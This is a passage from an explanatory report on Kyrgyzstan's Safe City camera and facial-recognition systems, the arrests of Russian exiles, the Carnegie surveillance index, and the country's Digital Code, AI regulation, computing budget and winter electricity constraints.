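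The missing certificates should have shown that Vega owed nothing to the tax service or the Social Fund, according to 24.kg's *Safe City*. Sunwin's price was 55% of Vega's. Orlova (2020) reported for 24.kg that by December 2020 Sunwin had signed an agreement and its staff were inspecting Bishkek street crossings with city officials.

On 20 May 2021 the GKNB detained Azamat Dyikanbaev, deputy head of the cabinet and minister of digital development. It suspected him of extorting an especially large sum in return for extending the second-stage contract (Dzhumashova, 2021, *Deputy Chairman of Cabinet of Ministers detained for money extortion*). According to the same article, the GKNB said it had acted on a statement from the foreign contractor's representative. The GKNB did not name the company, but Sunwin held the contract. President Japarov dismissed Dyikanbaev, who went into pre-trial detention.

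24.kg's *Ex-Digital Development Minister released on his own recognizance* reports that the authorities closed the extortion case in February 2022, but does not explain who made the decision or why. No conviction was reported, so the extortion remains an allegation, though the closure alone doesn't show that the GKNB was wrong. 24.kg's reports include no response from Dyikanbaev to the allegation. In 2024 the police detained him again, this time on suspicion of money laundering in an earlier job at the customs service. His lawyer denied that he had committed a crime, and he was later freed while that case continued.

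Sunwin appears to have delivered little. 24.kg's *All traffic violation cameras in Kyrgyzstan to be operational by year-end* (2025) reports that in 2025 the traffic police still counted 90 fixed and 20 mobile units from the first stage, plus 16 newer units on one highway. The plan for 2026 was to install 306 units, the same number as in Sunwin's tender.

### The police command centre

Kyrgyzstan got facial recognition through a separate deal, signed in March 2019 with China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state-owned company that specialises in defence electronics and police systems. The Interior Ministry, quoted by IRI, said that under the agreement CEIEC would deliver the equipment, set it up in a command centre and advise on the outdoor cameras, at no cost to the Kyrgyz budget. President Jeenbekov opened the centre in Bishkek on 31 October 2019 and valued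 the equipment at about $5 million, according to 24.kg's *Patrol Police Service starts working in Bishkek*.

The facial recognition system was smaller than officials suggested. 24.kg's *At least 60 face recognition cameras installed in Bishkek* reports that Prime Minister Mukhammedkaly Abylgaziev said the centre had at least 60 cameras with facial recognition. A police official said that only 20 of the 60 recognised faces, while 20 were panoramic and 20 were ordinary, according to 24.kg's *849 crimes solved in Bishkek with help of video surveillance cameras* (2021). He said the centre could also watch 319 Safe City cameras at 38 crossroads.

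That access connects the Russian traffic cameras to the Chinese police system. Yau, a researcher at the OSCE Academy in Bishkek, wrote in 2019 that CEIEC's technology was using Vega's equipment to identify people and locate vehicles. But facial recognition may not work on every camera an operator can watch, because cameras aimed at number plates may capture faces too small or blurred to match.

### From a face to an arrest

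CEIEC's software is not public, but facial recognition systems generally work the same way. The software finds each face in a video frame and turns it into a template, a list of numbers calculated so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares that template with templates made from photographs of wanted people and gives each pair a similarity score. When a score passes a threshold, an operator gets an alert and compares the pictures. If they seem to match, officers stop the person and check their identity.

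Each extra photograph on the list is another chance to be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the software wrongly matches an innocent passer-by to any one photograph, and let *N* be the number of photographs. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a million. With 1,000 photographs on the list, 10,000 innocent passers-by would set off about 10 false alerts, and with 85,000 photographs, about 815. Police can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the system will then miss more of the people they want. The operator will also fail to catch some false alerts, because the software flags strangers whose faces it scores as similar to those on the list.

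On 13 June 2023, the Interior Ministry said it had begun checking people against a database of suspects wanted by post-Soviet governments, including more than 85,000 names from its Russian counterparts. It said police had brought 57 people to precincts as a result since 2 June. RFE/RL's *Russia's Net Tightens Around Dissidents Sheltering In Kyrgyzstan* does not report how many of the 57 had been correctly identified.

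Three Russian opponents of the Kremlin were apparently among the foreigners detained. Alena Krylova, whom Russia accuses of helping to set up an "extremist" left-wing group, was walking in central Bishkek when police arrested her. Lev Skoryakin was wanted over a 2021 protest outside the Russian security service's building in Moscow, though a colleague says he did not attend it. Aleksei Rozhkov did not deny setting fire to a military recruitment office. Five to seven officers took him from his rented flat early one morning, and he was soon in Russian custody.

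The ministry did not name them, and the evidence that a camera led to each arrest is circumstantial. A camera could plausibly have led officers to Krylova, who was on the street. The case is weaker for Rozhkov, because officers who knew where he lived would not have needed a camera to recognise him, although one could have helped them find the address. Who was on the list matters more than whether cameras led to these arrests, because even a perfectly accurate system will find political exiles if Russia puts them on it.

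### The case for the cameras

Most of the arrests officials publicise are of ordinary criminal suspects. In November 2025 police used Safe City to find a man wanted in Moldova since 2016 on a rape charge, according to *Wanted foreigner detained in Bishkek using video surveillance system* (Nesterova, 2025). Almaz Batyrbaev, a deputy head of the public security service, said in autumn 2025 that the system had led to the detention of over 3,000 wanted people and reunited 234 missing people with their families.

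In 24.kg's *Interior Ministry*, he gives the same round number, "over 3,000", for cameras, solved crimes and wanted people detained, so the last two may be one statistic counted twice. He also said that Kyrgyzstan had no unsolved serious crimes such as robbery or rape, which is hard to believe of any country. The number of detentions is more credible. Police reported only 55 in roughly the first two years, when they had 20 face-recognition cameras in the Bishkek centre, but by 2025 they had about 1,500 cameras nationwide.

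Batyrbaev also said that the system doesn't track all passers-by and recognises only people wanted by the ministry or Interpol, according to 24.kg's *AI integration in surveillance cameras speeds up police work*. This can be true only in a limited sense, because the software has to analyse every face it captures to tell whether the person is wanted. How intrusive that is depends largely on whether the police then delete the images and templates, and he gave no retention period.

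The ministry was testing cameras that alert staff to fires and to gatherings of people. The crowd alerts could help in an emergency, but the police could also use them to reach a demonstration early, in a country where street protests brought down a president in 2020. The political cases documented so far involve the Russian exiles. Neither RFE/RL nor IRI describes the police using the cameras to identify a Kyrgyz protester or critic.

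### Legal objections

Human Rights Watch criticised the CEIEC deal when the command centre opened. It wrote that the constitution protected privacy and that Kyrgyz laws on biometric registration and personal information required consent to data collection, but with broad exemptions for national security and law enforcement. No law specifically covered facial recognition. The organisation argued that international law requires the state to keep biometric surveillance well regulated, narrow, and necessary and proportionate to a legitimate security goal. It asked the government to pause the rollout and disclose the deal, and objected that the public had never been consulted.

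The ministry said the agreement was "in the public domain", but Human Rights Watch could not find out what stopped CEIEC from seeing the data, and the company did not answer its letter. Kyrgyzstan has since adopted its 2025 Digital Code, which has its own data rules.

Local activists worried about both the Chinese suppliers and the Kyrgyz police. Tattu Mambetalieva of the Civil Initiative on Internet Policy told reporters that Chinese suppliers keep "open ports" for remote updates, which might give them access to the recordings. Dinara Oshurakhunova, from a committee of more than 70 NGOs that called for a moratorium on facial recognition, feared that Kyrgyz police would use what they collected to blackmail activists and political opponents.

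The domestic risk is better documented. Data from the Russian-supplied traffic cameras leaked soon after the system started, according to EUCAM's *Right to Privacy in Kyrgyzstan*, a commentary from a European research programme on Central Asia. It also reports that the state registration agency had been selling citizens' data to banks and telecoms companies since December 2017. A ban on Chinese equipment would not have prevented either case, because neither depended on a Chinese back door.

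### Who runs the cameras now

Vega's contracts expired on 17 September 2024, but the cameras kept working, according to AKIpress' *Safe City cameras continue to work* (2024). A year later, the cabinet transferred the traffic-violation system to Kyrgyztelecom, the national telephone company, and gave the presidential administration oversight, according to Aigyrov's *Smart City project now managed by Kyrgyztelecom* (2025). Краснова's *New violation detection complexes installed on Aitmatov Avenue in Bishkek* reports that the software in the city's newest traffic cameras comes from Kyzmat, a state institution also under the presidential administration. Interior Ministry staff watch the street cameras from situation centres.

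This makes the country less dependent on foreign contractors for traffic enforcement and ends the reported arrangement under which a private company earned more when drivers paid more fines. It also puts more of the system under the president's office.

The cameras have spread well beyond the capital. The regional figures in 24.kg's *Number of surveillance cameras in Kyrgyzstan planned to be increased to 20,000*, also from autumn 2025, add up to 2,144 Safe City cameras. This is fewer than the ministry's 3,000, perhaps because the two totals cover different sets of cameras. Bishkek had 651, the Naryn region had 207, and Osh, the second-largest city, had only 57. The government's target for the whole country is over 20,000.

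Schools in Bishkek also have face-recognition cameras. Privacy International's *109 schools install facial recognition in Kyrgyzstan capital*, an undated summary of a Kyrgyz news report, counts 218, of which 144 are connected to the police. Police said the cameras would improve security and pupils' behaviour, a much broader purpose than finding wanted criminals.

### Kyrgyzstan in the AIGS Index

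International comparisons often rely on the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) worked with one full-time researcher and some volunteers to search news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. He found AI surveillance in at least 75. For each of these, the index records any evidence of smart-city systems, facial recognition and smart policing, and whether Chinese or American companies supply the technology.

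The index counts one camera the same as 10,000 and lawful use the same as unlawful use, so it does not rank countries by how much they watch people. Feldstein chose not to score countries because governments hide so much that he thought the scores would reflect the researcher's bias.

Kyrgyzstan's 2019 entry lists it as an electoral autocracy with a "partly free" internet and the 118th-largest military budget. It has ticks in five of six columns, one of which is for membership of China's Belt and Road investment programme. The column without a tick is presumably American technology, because Huawei is the only key company listed.

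That choice is odd because by September 2019, when the index came out, the Huawei agreement had been cancelled for about a year, Vega's cameras were issuing fines, and CEIEC had signed its deal with the police. The index does list CEIEC for Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela. The most likely explanation is that the Huawei agreement got more press coverage when it was announced than when it was cancelled, a weakness of any index built from public reports. Feldstein himself warns that Huawei may have an incentive to advertise its surveillance work.

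*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance research firm IPVM, argues that the index also misses a great deal, because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision sells AI cameras in virtually every country. Feldstein (2022) updated the index in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which covers 179 countries, adds social media surveillance and finds AI or big-data surveillance in 97, up from 75. Some of that increase reflects the wider definition rather than new surveillance.

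## What can Kyrgyzstan's digital plans, law and power supply do for AI?

The cameras are part of a wider effort to digitise the Kyrgyz state, in which AI has gradually become more important. The 2017 programme, Taza Koom ("clean society"), aimed mainly to put public services online and reduce corruption. Its successor, Digital Kyrgyzstan 2019–2023, added AI, big data and cloud computing, and promised a legal basis for AI. The government described these aims in its answers to a questionnaire from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2020), and said it had not yet adopted any provisions specifically for AI, such as a copyright rule for works made by machines.

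The current programme is the President of the Kyrgyz Republic's *Digital Transformation of the Kyrgyz Republic for 2024-2028* (2024), a concept attached to a decree of 5 April 2024. According to its introduction, AI raises productivity several times over and permanently changes professions.

### How agencies share records

Tunduk is the system through which Kyrgyz agencies exchange data, and also the name of the mobile app that citizens use for public services. It follows the model of Estonia's X-Road, in which there is no central database. Each agency keeps its own records and connects to the others through a security server. Suppose a benefits office needs to know whether an applicant is married:

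1. The office's server sends the civil registry a signed and encrypted request with the applicant's identification number.
2. The registry's server checks that the office has permission to ask this question.
3. The registry looks up the record and sends back the answer, not the whole file.
4. Both servers log the exchange, so an auditor can later see who asked about whom.

The state had launched 191 public services through Tunduk, according to mts.kg's *In Kyrgyzstan, the Digital Code was adopted*. The figure doesn't show how often people use them. Infodocs, a separate system for official documents, had 162,000 users and 33.7 million registered documents.

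An AI system could also draw on these records, but connecting two databases does not make their contents consistent. When the government sent its draft Digital Code to the parliament, the Jogorku Kenesh, it admitted in the explanatory note that agencies stored data in incompatible formats and that neither the state nor business used government data for analysis or decisions (*Справка-обоснование к проекту Цифрового кодекса Кыргызской Республики*, Jogorku Kenesh website).

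### The end of the digital ministry

In March 2025 President Japarov renamed the digital ministry the Ministry of Digital Development and Innovative Technologies and gave it more functions, partly because of AI (Osmonalieva, 2025, *President renames Digital Development Ministry, expands its functions*). He abolished the ministry thirteen months later.

The decree of 30 April 2026 stated that businesses still faced bureaucratic barriers and that parts of the e-government system worked badly, especially in the regions, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency citing the president's press service. The ministry's staff, resources and functions went to the Presidential Affairs Department, which some English reports call the presidential administration. The department now coordinates government services, electronic signatures, telecommunications and AI, according to 24.kg's *Ministry of Digital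 Development to be abolished in Kyrgyzstan*. On 14 May it also received the ministry's 78.3% stake in Kyrgyztelecom, Akchabar reported, and with it control of the company that runs the traffic cameras. The minister, Azamat Zhamangulov, formally left office on 23 July, at his own request according to the official announcement in Azattyk's *Жоюлуп кеткен Санарип министрлигинин башчысы кызматтан бошотулду*.

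On 26 August 2026, Japarov also signed a decree recommending that the Presidential Affairs Department liquidate Tunduk's operator and pass its work to Kyzmat, the department's own software institution. K-News' *Указом президента ликвидируется «Тундук», его функции и активы передаются ГУ «Кызмат»* (2026) prints the text. The stated reason was that Tunduk and Kyzmat were duplicating each other's work. The app and its services were to continue unchanged. Japarov had earlier turned the operator from a state institution into a state-owned company and given it the work of several other digital agencies, to foster competition in building and maintaining state systems, according to 24.kg's *President of Kyrgyzstan transfers some ministerial powers to Tunduk*.

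The decree amends an earlier text that had named the Tunduk company and Kyzmat as the "sole suppliers" of certain work, presumably for state information systems. The new text names only Kyzmat. This creates a monopoly inside the president's office, although the plan was meant to foster competition. A single supplier may well coordinate better than two.

### The Digital Code

A presidential decree ordered the drafting of a digital code in December 2020. The government put the draft online for comment in August 2023, and only nine users commented. Parliament adopted the Code on 18 June 2025. President Japarov signed it on 31 July (Akchabar, *The President signed the Digital Code*, 4 August 2025), and it was to take effect six months later, according to 24.kg's *President of Kyrgyzstan Sadyr Japarov signs Digital Code*.

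The Code combines rules from five earlier laws (on electronic government, electronic signatures, biometric registration, personal information and communications) and about 100 lesser acts. It prevails where another act conflicts with it. *Цифровой кодекс*, a set of slides from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), describes the finished Code in plainly favorable terms.

In the Code's scheme, an AI system is a kind of "digital technological system", the same broad class as data centres and telecommunications networks. The general rule is that anyone may design, develop and use AI in Kyrgyzstan without restriction. Three categories are exceptions:

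| Category | Which systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Those that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights and basic freedoms | Nobody may use them |
| High-risk | Those that increase risks to life, health, constitutional rights, public order, economic stability or the environment | Risk management, testing, documentation and human control |
| Limited transparency | Those that interact with people | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |

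The categories come from the EU's AI Act, but the drafters deliberately left out much of its oversight system. They created no new regulator, and certification is voluntary for most systems. The most important difference is that the owner of a system decides whether it is high-risk.

If the owner decides that it is, the system must be explainable, accurate and secure, its training data must meet quality standards, and people must be able to oversee it and intervene. The owner must also confirm that it meets the mandatory requirements and publish the test results. People and organisations that use AI have fewer duties, chiefly to disclose that they use it in certain cases.

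In December 2025 the cabinet specified some of the details. All owners of AI systems must assess safety at every stage of a system's life, whatever their form of ownership or "departmental affiliation", according to 24.kg's *Cabinet approves requirements for safety and quality of AI systems*. That wording covers ministries as well as companies.

The Code also leaves much of the detail to industry. It encourages AI owners to form professional associations, which must adopt a code of ethics and methods for assessing danger, managing risk, designing systems and handling data. An association that supervises its own members has a conflict of interest, though it may know more about their products than a civil servant.

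Companies that want to try something the Code doesn't allow can apply for a regulatory sandbox, a temporary exemption from some of its duties. The president approves each one. In the draft, an exemption could last three years, followed by six months to extend it or change the law, and the results had to be published as open data.

### Personal and biometric data

An organisation may process personal data without consent if it needs the data to fulfil a contract, meet a legal duty, protect someone's vital interests, carry out a public task or pursue its own legitimate interests. Otherwise it needs consent that is voluntary, specific and informed. People can ask to see, correct, move or delete their data, and object to its use. The National Investment Agency and Baker Tilly's *Personal Data* (2026) sets out these rules for investors and names the authority in charge as the State Agency for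 Personal Data Protection, a body under the cabinet.

AI developers benefit from the rule on anonymised data. Once an organisation has removed everything that identifies a person, it can use the records without consent for purposes such as research. Anyone who wants to assert rights over such records must first prove that the records are about them, which is difficult because anonymisation is meant to remove the evidence.

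Biometric data, such as a face template or fingerprint, count as personal data. The Code accepts them as a means of identification and carries over the existing rules on biometric registration. The explanatory note said that earlier law did not clearly forbid agencies from requiring biometrics for public services, and called for a guarantee against discrimination for people who refuse. Such a guarantee would help someone who refuses a face scan when applying for a certificate, but not someone walking past a police camera, who has no chance to refuse.

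The Code gives state bodies more freedom than companies. They need no consent when they exercise public powers, although they may not collect more data than the task requires. Public services must normally go through the "national digital ecosystem", a shared framework that includes Tunduk and has registers, pre-launch tests and a complaints procedure. Services of the national security agency (GKNB) are exempt, which probably means that its systems escape the ordinary checks on government software, whatever duties the AI chapter places on it in theory.

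### A refused loan

A bank's software turns down a loan application within seconds, and no employee looks at it. How much does the Code help the applicant?

The bank did not need separate consent to process the application, because the applicant had asked for a contract. But it may use only data relevant to the loan. If the app also copied the applicant's phone contacts, the bank would have to show why it needed them.

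Before using the model, the bank had to decide whether it was high-risk. There is a good case that it was, because credit decisions can affect people's rights and bad lending can threaten economic stability. The bank would then have to make the system explainable to the applicant and publish its test results. But the bank makes this judgement itself and has a financial reason to decide that the model is not high-risk.

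After the refusal, the applicant can demand that the bank stop deciding automatically and have a person review the case. The ICNL slides describe automated decisions as ones that create, change or end a legal relationship, and a bank could argue that a refusal does none of these because no contract existed. A court would probably have to decide. If the review goes ahead, the employee may still refuse the loan, since the Code gives nobody a right to one.

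The right to correct data may be more useful. If the model relied on a debt that the applicant has since repaid, the applicant can ask for the record, have it corrected and apply again. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces fines for digital violations* lists a fine of 2,000 to 5,000 som (about $23 to $57) for a bank that refuses to supply or change the data. The largest AI fine, for illegal use with malicious purpose, is 65,000 som (about $740) for a company. A bank could save more than that by not employing anyone to review rejected applications. The applicant can also sue for damages, which may worry the bank more.

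### Are light rules enough?

The drafters argue for light regulation because no country yet has a proven way to regulate AI, so copying the heaviest model would be foolish. Kyrgyzstan has only about 40 AI firms. Mandatory certification would cost a five-person company nearly as much as a large one, and few local experts might be qualified to do it. Clear rules and sandboxes might also attract foreign investors, although investors will also care about courts, sanctions and electricity.

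This argument is reasonable for private firms, since most of their products will do little harm, but it is much weaker for the state. Customers can leave a bank whose software treats people badly, but they can't choose a different police force. When the Interior Ministry runs facial recognition, the December rules have it assess the danger itself as the system's owner, just as a start-up would.

The government also expected the Code to need no extra money from the budget, which suggests nobody planned for inspectors who could test a ministry's software. The cabinet can choose the regulators, and the personal data agency answers to the cabinet. The Presidential Affairs Department coordinates AI policy and owns Kyzmat, which builds the government's systems. If the department also becomes the regulator for those systems, it will be inspecting the work of an organization it owns.

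Citizens have some protection with public digital services. They can complain to the regulator, which has 14 working days to examine the case and can issue binding orders. The provider then has five working days to fix the problem, and the citizen can still go to court. This could work well for a delayed certificate, but it is much less likely to help someone who never learns that a camera flagged them.

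A sensible compromise would keep the light rules for companies but require an outside assessment of any high-risk system that a state body uses. There are probably few such systems, so the assessments would cost little.

### How many processors?

The government has spent modestly on computing. The 2024 budget included $7 million for digital transformation, to cover both a national data centre and upgrades to existing systems, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Kyrgyzstan Country Commercial Guide*.

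*Kyrgyzstan — live B2G AI report*, a website that pitches government contracts to vendors, reports a $2.5 million tender for a cluster of graphics processors, with a deadline of 30 June 2026. The site is not very reliable. It names Talant Sultanov as the last digital minister, while Azattyk and the dismissal decree name Zhamangulov. The tender may have been changed or never awarded.

If the figure is right, it would not buy much. The servers in the American smuggling case described earlier cost about $227,000 each. At that price:

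$2,500,000 ÷ $227,000 ≈ 11 servers.

With the usual eight processors in each, that makes 88. Smugglers may pay more than a government would, but a government also has to buy networking, storage and cooling. A cluster of this size could adapt an existing open model to Kyrgyz and run it for a few agencies, but it could not train a leading model from scratch.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks Kyrgyzstan 116th of 195 countries in its 2025 Government AI Readiness Index. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) built the index from 69 indicators in six areas, including policy, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in government. It measures how far a government can harness AI for the public's benefit, while earlier editions covered only AI in public services, so a change in rank since 2024 may reflect the wider scope. The index was published in January 2026, before the ministry was abolished.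 A country can also score well on plans and laws without owning many processors.

At an announcement in China in September 2026, Kyrgyzstan became one of the founders of an international organisation for AI cooperation. Membership may bring training and easier access to Chinese technology. It could also make the country more dependent on Chinese suppliers, which it already relies on for surveillance.

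### Cheap power, except in winter

Kyrgyzstan's natural advantage ought to be electricity. Most of it comes from hydropower, much of that from the Toktogul reservoir and the dams below it, and the price is low. Cryptocurrency mining is a good test of this advantage, because miners, like AI data centres, fill buildings with processors that run day and night. (Mining is a different business from the A7A5 token trade, which needs hardly any electricity.)

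In 2025 miners used 213.3 million kWh, or 1.1% of national consumption. Spread over the year, this is

213,300,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 24,300 kW,

or about 24 MW. But they used nothing in December, when the farms were shut for the winter. Over the other eleven months, the average was closer to 27 MW. The country has only two legal farms, and they pay a higher tariff than households do, so the very cheap electricity for which Kyrgyzstan is known is not on offer to them.

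Electricity runs short in winter, when many homes use electric heating and the least water flows into the reservoirs. Water released in autumn is no longer available to generate power in February. The country has to import electricity and restrict consumption, and it has declared an energy emergency until the end of 2026. Cryptocurrency miners are easy to cut off because they employ few people and can restart in spring.

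An AI data centre is harder to switch off, because a hospital's diagnostic tool or a service in the Tunduk app has to work in January too. Some of the training could move to the summer, since a training run can pause and continue later from a saved copy.

Idle AI hardware is also expensive. If the $2.5 million cluster lasts five years, it loses about $42,000 in value every month, whether it runs or not. If it draws 150 kW with cooling, it would use about 112,000 kWh in December, which would cost some $11,000 at 10 cents a kWh. Even at 30 cents, roughly what power from a diesel generator might cost, the bill would be $33,000, so the owner would do better to pay for expensive winter power than to shut down. A reliable supply therefore matters more for AI than a cheap one, which is nearly the opposite of what miners need.

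A cluster that small would use about 1.3 million kWh a year, less than 1% of what the miners used. The grid could supply it through the winter if the government gave it priority, and money is the tighter limit. A data centre as large as the whole mining industry would need around $400 million of servers at the same prices, and 18 million kWh in December alone, when the government is asking households to save power. Its investor would probably have to arrange its own winter supply, through import contracts or a new power plant, and would then lose much of the price advantage that made Kyrgyzstan attractive.
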